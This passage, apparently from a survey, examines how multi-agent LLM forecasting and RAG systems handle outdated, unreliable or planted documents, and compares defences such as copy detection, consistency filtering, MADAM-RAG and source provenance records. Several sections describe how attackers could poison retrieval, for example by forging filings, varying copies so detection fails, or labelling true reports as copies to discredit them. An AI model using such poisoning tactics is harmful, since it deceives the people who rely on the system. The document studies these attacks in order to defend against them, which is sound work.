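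Zheng and Zhang weight each model by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. A confident mistake therefore lowers a model's weight sharply. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions and 0.02 on the tenth has a weight of 0.62 before rescaling, while a model that always gives it 0.70 has a weight of 0.70.

In the hardest test, three real models answered economics questions alongside five artificial experts that were reliable in other subjects but confidently wrong in economics. A majority vote was right 71.56% of the time, an equal average of probabilities 67.41%, and the weighted average 88.89%. The vote may have usually been right despite the unreliable majority because the questions had up to ten options, so wrong votes could be split among several answers. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong votes would go to the same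 answer.

These weights need enough data for each subject. On a panel of seven real models, accuracy rose from 85.85% with five known questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. With only five, one overall weight per model did better (86.52%). Yao and colleagues also found that, with a single round of past grades, their combined answers scored below the average of the individual agents. *EMS* (2026) deals with this by starting every agent at a neutral reliability of one half and adjusting it only as relevant history accumulates.

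Jin and colleagues use agents' past reliability to label their answers as high or low confidence during the debate. Their full system also shows agents relevant past cases. On economics questions where most agents began with a wrong answer, it reached 29.41% accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 17.65% for ordinary debate, but still answered about 70% of the questions wrong.

All of these methods assume that an agent's past faults will recur. Zheng and Zhang's artificial experts were wrong about economics in both the calibration questions and the test. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption in a controlled experiment, where one peer is right and the other wrong in all five rounds of their history and on the current question. With private documents, the fault may lie in what an agent received for the current question, which its past record does little to predict.

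A calculation shows how this can go wrong. In a yes-or-no vote among agents that err independently, the best weight for each agent is the log-odds of its accuracy. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for agents whose accuracy is known. Suppose the archive agent's articles are relevant to nine questions in ten, and it answers 95% of those correctly. On the rest, its articles are stale and it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, which gives it a weight of 2.25. The news and filings agents are each right 70% of the time, so their combined weight is 1.69. The archive agent therefore outvotes them whenever both disagree with it, even on questions where its articles are stale.

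This is the best policy for someone who knows only the records, because the archive agent is right in 64% of those disagreements. But when its articles are stale, it is right in only 16% of disagreements, and its weight should be zero. Setting the weight correctly therefore requires some information about today's articles.

In InfoDelphi, records would be even less useful. All three agents run the same model and get new documents for every question, so over time their records should become nearly equal, and weighting by record would barely change the combined forecast. A record is more informative if an agent always reads the same source. For example, an agent that relies on an unreliable trade newsletter will build up a poor record, which reflects the newsletter's quality as much as the agent's.

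Updating each agent's track record after every question helps with persistent faults. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) scores each agent on its earlier answers and uses the score to weight later ones. *Σ-Mem* (2026) also records which agents tend to succeed or fail together, which could stop a system from treating two agents with the same source as independent. But neither record can reveal a document planted for the first time, and a forecasting system can't update its records until the question resolves.

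### When most agents are misled

The median can be used without knowing the agents' track records, and it protects well against a misled minority. If fewer than half of the forecasts rest on bad evidence, the median always lies within the range of the sound ones, however extreme the bad ones are. A majority vote on a yes-or-no question protects in a similar way if the agents with sound evidence agree.

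Both fail when most agents are misled. Suppose the filings agent also has only stale material, so the forecasts are 0.70, 0.02 and 0.02, and the chief executive leaves. The median is 0.02, with a squared error of 0.96. The confidence-weighted pool gives 0.03 and the mean log-odds gives 0.09. The arithmetic mean comes closest at 0.25, with a squared error of 0.57, because it always gives the minority forecast some weight, but it is still on the wrong side of 0.5.

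One false story can reach several agents, and one misled agent can persuade others, so a majority can be misled without several independent mistakes. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), five agents read material designed to mislead them, and a majority vote made their shared but unsupported interpretation the system's decision. In the MINT debates, voting did better than taking the last speaker's answer only while misinformed agents were a minority.

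Changing the combination rule does not help once every agent has reached the same wrong conclusion. In the Iran example, all four rules give a combined forecast between 0.995 and 0.997 for an event that the market resolved as No.

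## Checks on evidence and sources

Since no combination rule can correct an error that every agent shares, developers also need ways to catch bad documents. They can check documents before dividing them among agents, have agents question the documents during discussion, or test the group's answer before accepting it. Checking before the split lets one program compare all the documents. Once InfoDelphi has divided them, no agent can see that one of its private articles and one of a peer's are versions of the same press release.

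### Before the documents are divided

A simple check marks documents down when they come from a type of source that is often wrong. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* multiplies each document's retrieval score by a reliability score for its source type. For example, a forum post with a retrieval score of 0.8 and a reliability score of 0.5 would score 0.40, below a newspaper article with a retrieval score of 0.5 and a reliability score of 0.9, which would score 0.45.

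In InfoDelphi, ranking a misleading page lower could turn it from public evidence into private evidence, because the lower half of the ranking goes to individual agents. To remove the page altogether, the system would also have to drop the lowest-ranked documents.

The method assumes that a source's type predicts whether its documents are sound. Last year's articles from a respected newspaper would keep their high score, and so would a false agency story that most respected newspapers had reprinted. An optional step passes reliability on to documents with similar content, which might benefit a forgery that imitates a trusted article.

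Rejecting a whole document also discards whatever is true in it. *ReliableRAG* (2026) therefore evaluates individual facts and reasons from those that seem correct, even if they come from a poor source. It reports that its accuracy hardly fell as the share of deceptive documents rose, while the accuracy of CrAM and Exclusion, two methods that rely on document credibility, fell substantially. But the evaluator has to recognise which facts are false, which is hard when most documents repeat the same falsehood and the model has no other knowledge of the subject, as with a recent board decision.

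**Documents with a common origin.** Language-model judges can mistake several copies of one news report for independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests a check for new names or quotations in each report. Without the check, a judge accepted 67% of the false claims that reworded copies supported. With it, the judge accepted 41% when the check's misses were independent of one another, and 14% on real articles. But the check recognised only 17% of naturally occurring articles that derived from the same source, so it seems to detect rewrites by language models much better than ordinary journalistic borrowing.

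A single missed copy makes one source look like two. If ten reports consist of an original and nine copies, and the check independently misses each copy 10% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Someone who plants several versions of a report can also invent a new detail for each to make the copies harder to detect.

Labels showing a report's origin can help, but models respond to them unevenly. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly ignored a false claim that reports were independent, which an attacker might make. But when a note labelled the reports as sharing an origin, it trusted them even less than a single report, so an attacker might discredit true reports by labelling them as copies. Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash responded better to a table of origins than to an instruction, and phi4 ignored both.

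These checks work only if dependence between sources leaves a trace. Sources that agree on a lie and write it up separately don't copy one another, so there is no copying to detect. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* suggests looking at agency credits and shared errors, and also at evidence outside the text, such as who owns the outlets and when each article appeared. Even a perfect check would only reduce ten copies to one source, without showing whether that source was right.

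Some retrieval methods provably resist a limited number of bad documents. The limit matters because errors increase quickly with each one added. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, altered passages that a small Llama model used to check factual claims. The falsehoods fooled the model in 0.4% of cases with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

*With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes RobustRAG as a method that processes retrieved passages separately and then combines the results. This keeps a bad passage from affecting how the model reads the others, but the combined result still depends on having enough sound passages.

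*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) instead looks for contradictions between documents and keeps the largest set in which no two contradict each other. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the chance of keeping any malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved documents grows. These conditions include that the contradiction checker makes few mistakes and that the sound documents can form the largest set. If six planted documents agree with one another and contradict two sound ones, the method keeps the six planted documents.

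This approach can also miss outdated evidence. A report that the board extended the chief executive's contract last year does not contradict a newer report that it has hired a search firm. Both are true, so both can stay in the set, although the older one is misleading about December.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) samples groups of three texts from the eight it retrieves and combines the groups in a way designed to withstand corruption. Its default test poisons 20% of the eight texts, rounded down to one text, which leaves 35 of the 56 possible groups with no poisoned text. If two texts were poisoned, only 20 groups would be clean, so most groups would contain poisoned text even though three quarters of the texts were sound.

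Dividing the evidence among agents weakens any method that needs most documents to be sound. Three bad documents are a tenth of InfoDelphi's 30, but one agent could receive all three among its five private documents. The system should therefore apply a robust method to the full collection before dividing it.

### During discussion

**One agent per document.** Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, take the division of evidence to its limit. In their system, MADAM-RAG, every agent has exactly one document, so a false document is bad private evidence in the sense used here. The system works in four steps:

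1. Each agent answers the question from its own document, without seeing the others.
2. An aggregator, which is another language-model call, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's answer and explanation, looks at its own document again, and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The aggregator summarises again. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

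The aggregator may return several answers if the question is ambiguous. For example, two documents may give different birth years for Michael Jordan because one is about the basketball player and the other about a professor. The aggregator has to distinguish this ambiguity from an error, such as a third document with an invented year, which it should reject.

Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 5.53 documents each. An average of 3.84 of these documents support one of the valid answers, and the other 1.70 contain misinformation or irrelevant text. The researchers created the misinformation by replacing the correct name or value in a real document with a plausible wrong one. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

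The evaluation also included 1,000 questions from FaithEval, in which documents conflict but only one answer is right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first on FaithEval and then on RAMDocs. Astute RAG, one of the comparison methods, sorts the documents and the model's own knowledge into groups and answers from the most reliable group.

| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
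|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7 / 5.8 | 27.3 / 32.6 | 37.1 / 31.8 | 43.1 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.4 / 4.2 | 38.5 / 20.6 | 44.6 / 20.8 | 57.7 / 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.0 / 2.5 | 21.0 / 25.0 | 34.0 / 13.0 | 38.5 / 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG scored 15.8 to 19.2 points higher on FaithEval than putting all the documents in one prompt, but only 1.8 to 5.8 points higher on RAMDocs. For Llama, the RAMDocs gain was nine questions out of 500.

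Most of the FaithEval gain seems to come from the aggregator. With Llama, using the aggregator raised accuracy by 19 points, while allowing three rounds instead of one raised it by 5.3. Without the aggregator, the system simply joined the agents' answers together, and the extra rounds were worth 21.1 points. These differences imply the following accuracies:

| | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
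| Answers joined together | 3.0% | 24.1% |
| With the aggregator | 37.8% | 43.1% |

(Wang and colleagues print 30.00 for the top-left figure, but their other numbers add up only if it is 3.00.)

A joined answer is wrong if even one agent still gives the false answer. The rise from 3.0% to 24.1% therefore suggests that some agents with false documents dropped those answers during the debate. But many evidently did not, and the aggregator had to discard their answers. As in the MINT debates, the group often overruled misinformed agents without convincing them.

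Wang and colleagues then took 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three documents promoting the same false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both the single prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained the highest at every level of misinformation. With three false documents and two true ones, most agents are misinformed, so the aggregator can no longer rely on how many agents support an answer.

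It is unclear whether newer work has overtaken MADAM-RAG. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts the idea to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The adapted system beat single-prompt methods on its original benchmark, but the texts were so regular that a program with fixed rules could extract the answers perfectly. On more natural text, the system did worse than a single prompt. This casts some doubt on MADAM-RAG's approach, but the test used a different system and different data. The three models that Wang and colleagues used date from 2024, and a current model that reads all the documents at once might need less help from a debate.

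**A warning in the prompt.** Becker and colleagues tried a much simpler remedy in their MINT debates, adding a sentence that told agents the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 0.18 under voting and up to 0.28 when the last speaker decided. Under voting, it clearly helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, all except Llama-3.3-70B on the factual questions.

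With only one misinformed agent, the warning raised accuracy by 0.06 to 0.10 on WinoGrande, and on ETHICS for GPT-OSS-120B. In the other cases, the uninformed agents usually outvoted the misinformed one even without the warning. When the passage was true or absent, the warning changed accuracy under voting by −0.06 to +0.03, and none of these changes was statistically significant. A developer can therefore add the warning without first knowing whether the documents are reliable.

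The warning doesn't specify what is wrong with a document, so it probably works by making the model rely more on what it learned in training. That would make the warning less useful for forecasts, and the news agent might also discount its own report when it is reliable. In MINT, doubting a true passage did little harm, perhaps because the models could often answer without it.

**New searches between rounds.** An agent with outdated documents can correct itself if it can search for newer ones. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system in which one agent searches a Wikipedia collection and the other searches the web. Each agent retrieves three documents and judges the claim. In the next round, it reads its opponent's answer, may rewrite its query, and retrieves documents again.

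A new search can find facts that the first search missed. For a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, the early queries returned only season statistics, but a later query for his career total found 1,860 runs batted in. In another case, the web agent found that a police chief had recently died, which contradicted the claim. The benchmark still counted the claim as true because its labels were older than the news.

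Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 200 claims from each of four collections. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for MADKE, a debate system that retrieves documents only once, at the start. With Llama-3.3-70B, the averages were 74.0% and 56.5%. Rewriting the queries contributed little, adding 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0 points on three collections (two to five claims out of 200) and nothing on the fourth. Using different sources mattered more. When both agents searched the same source, either Wikipedia or the web, GPT-4o-mini averaged about 63%.

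A new search can also confirm an error. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) found that when a query contains a false premise, retrieval by similarity tends to return documents that support the premise. An archive agent that searches for "chief executive contract extension" will probably find more articles about the extension. A query such as "chief executive latest news" doesn't presuppose an extension and is more likely to find articles about the search firm.

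**Choosing who speaks and when to stop.** The evidence that would expose a bad document may already be in the group, with an agent that has not mentioned it. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, use a controller to draw such evidence out. After each message, every agent reports its probabilities, and the controller measures six features of the discussion:

- the group's uncertainty
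- disagreement between agents
- new evidence in the latest message
- repetition in the latest message
- the length of the discussion
- signs that the group is agreeing too early

The controller then asks one agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, or share new evidence. For a challenge or an explanation, it picks the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average. For new evidence, it picks the agent that has spoken least, because that agent is likely to have the most left to share. Some versions of the controller can also end the discussion and call a vote.

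On the HiddenBench puzzles, a controller with fixed rules averaged 0.83 across 12 models. Agents that spoke in a fixed order averaged 0.26, and agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them averaged 0.70. In the version of the controller that could call a vote, removing requests for concise evidence from the least-heard agent lowered accuracy by 13.8 points, while removing challenges did not change accuracy.

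Stopping early lowered the success rate. In 400 trials with Qwen3-8B, in which the system picked at random from the actions it had approved, discussions without a voting option lasted 9.5 rounds and succeeded 82.75% of the time. With the option to call a vote, they lasted 5.4 rounds and succeeded 63.00% of the time.

Before each message, Consilience tries every available request and scores the discussion that would follow. It also comes with a statistical guarantee that limits, with a chosen probability, how much worse the controller's choice can score than the best alternative. This does not guarantee a correct answer, because the score is built from the six measures above, none of which records whether a fact is true. The guarantee also appears to add little accuracy, since the rule-based controller averaged about 0.82 on the same models without it.

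False evidence could turn off the controller's alarm for early agreement. If the group gives its leading answer a probability of 0.9 and the latest message has a new-evidence score of 0.1, the alarm value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The value drops to zero once the new-evidence score reaches 0.3. A forged filing that nobody else has seen would probably score well above 0.3, because it is new and seems decisive.

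Neither Jeong and colleagues nor Babu and colleagues gave an agent false private evidence on purpose. Tool-MAD's agents may have retrieved some unreliable pages by chance, but every private fact in HiddenBench is true. On puzzles with false facts, challenges might matter more and requests for new evidence might do harm.

### Before the group accepts an answer

A check at the end of a discussion can cover everything the agents have said, but by then they may have settled on their answers. In some MINT debates, a verifier listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed 2% to 25% of the final answers and never raised accuracy. On ETHICS, it lowered accuracy by 0.07 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.08 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Becker and colleagues note that the verifier ran only after the agents had stated their solutions, and conclude that a remedy has to act during the discussion.

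The test covered only groups in which one of the three agents was misinformed. The majority in these groups was often right already, so the verifier had less to correct. A verifier might help a fully misinformed group more, particularly if it could look up the disputed claims.

When both agents agree on an answer, Tool-MAD accepts it only if each agent's statements are sufficiently relevant to the claim and faithful to the documents that agent retrieved. Faithfulness is the share of an agent's statements that its documents support, and the threshold is 0.7. If the agents fail these tests or still disagree after the last round, a judge reads the whole debate and both sides' documents and decides.

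This catches agents that invent facts, but it misses false claims in the documents themselves. When the archive agent writes that the board has extended the contract, its article fully supports the statement, so the statement's faithfulness is 1. If its peer has a similar article, both agents pass and the case never reaches the judge. The judge is therefore more useful against polarisation than against false consensus.

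If the system recorded where each claim came from, it could check the sources behind an agreement. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes such a record, modelled on the way Islamic scholars traced and graded the people who passed on sayings of the Prophet. Each claim carries the chain of sources and agents that passed it on. A second chain strengthens a weak claim only if the two chains are independent and convey the same meaning in different words.

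In its tests, the system upgraded 68 of 136 claims in one collection and every claim in two others (603 and 104). It also correctly refused an upgrade in eight control cases, including one where the chains shared an earlier source. But the researchers had labelled good sources as weak for the experiment, so the tests do not show what happens with sources that are actually unreliable. The method also needs complete chains, because a newspaper that rewrites a press release without crediting it would appear to be an independent source making the same claim.

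### Costs and coverage

The table compares the remedies for a group like InfoDelphi's. Few of the tests separated outdated, unreliable and adversarial evidence, so most entries in the last three columns are inferences from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Outdated | Unreliable | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for source types | One score per document | No | If the type has a low score | If the source looks poor |
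| Check for copies | Comparisons between documents | No | Limits double counting | Simple rewrites only |
| Largest consistent set | Up to 435 comparisons for 30 documents | If more documents contradict it | If more documents contradict it | If more documents contradict it |
| MADAM-RAG | About 20 model calls | If a peer's document exposes it | If a peer's document exposes it | Less often as false documents multiply |
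| Warning sentence | Almost none | If the model knows better | If the model knows better | If the model knows better |
| New searches | At least 12 model calls and six searches | Often | If a better source turns up | If the search results are sound |
| Consilience | At least 20 model calls per message | If a peer has a newer fact | If a peer has a better source | If a peer can disprove it |
| Final verifier | One model call | Untested | Untested | No gain in MINT |
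| Record of sources | A record for every claim | If it includes dates | If it grades sources accurately | If the chain exposes the forgery |

The figure for MADAM-RAG assumes RAMDocs' average of 5.53 documents, so each round needs 5.53 agent calls and one aggregator call, or about 20 calls over three rounds. Tool-MAD needs six queries and six answers over three rounds, plus calls to score the answers and sometimes a call to a judge. Consilience needs many more calls because it tries four requests before each message. With four agents, each trial needs one message and four new sets of probabilities, so the four trials take 20 calls. A discussion of nine or ten messages would take nearly 200.

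Adding the warning and publication dates that InfoDelphi's prompt leaves out would take almost no extra work. Ahmed and colleagues found that a date alone often fails to change a model's answer, so the system might use its next few calls to search for newer reports about the claims that matter most to the forecast. In the chief executive example, one search for recent news about the board could give the archive agent information missing from its articles.
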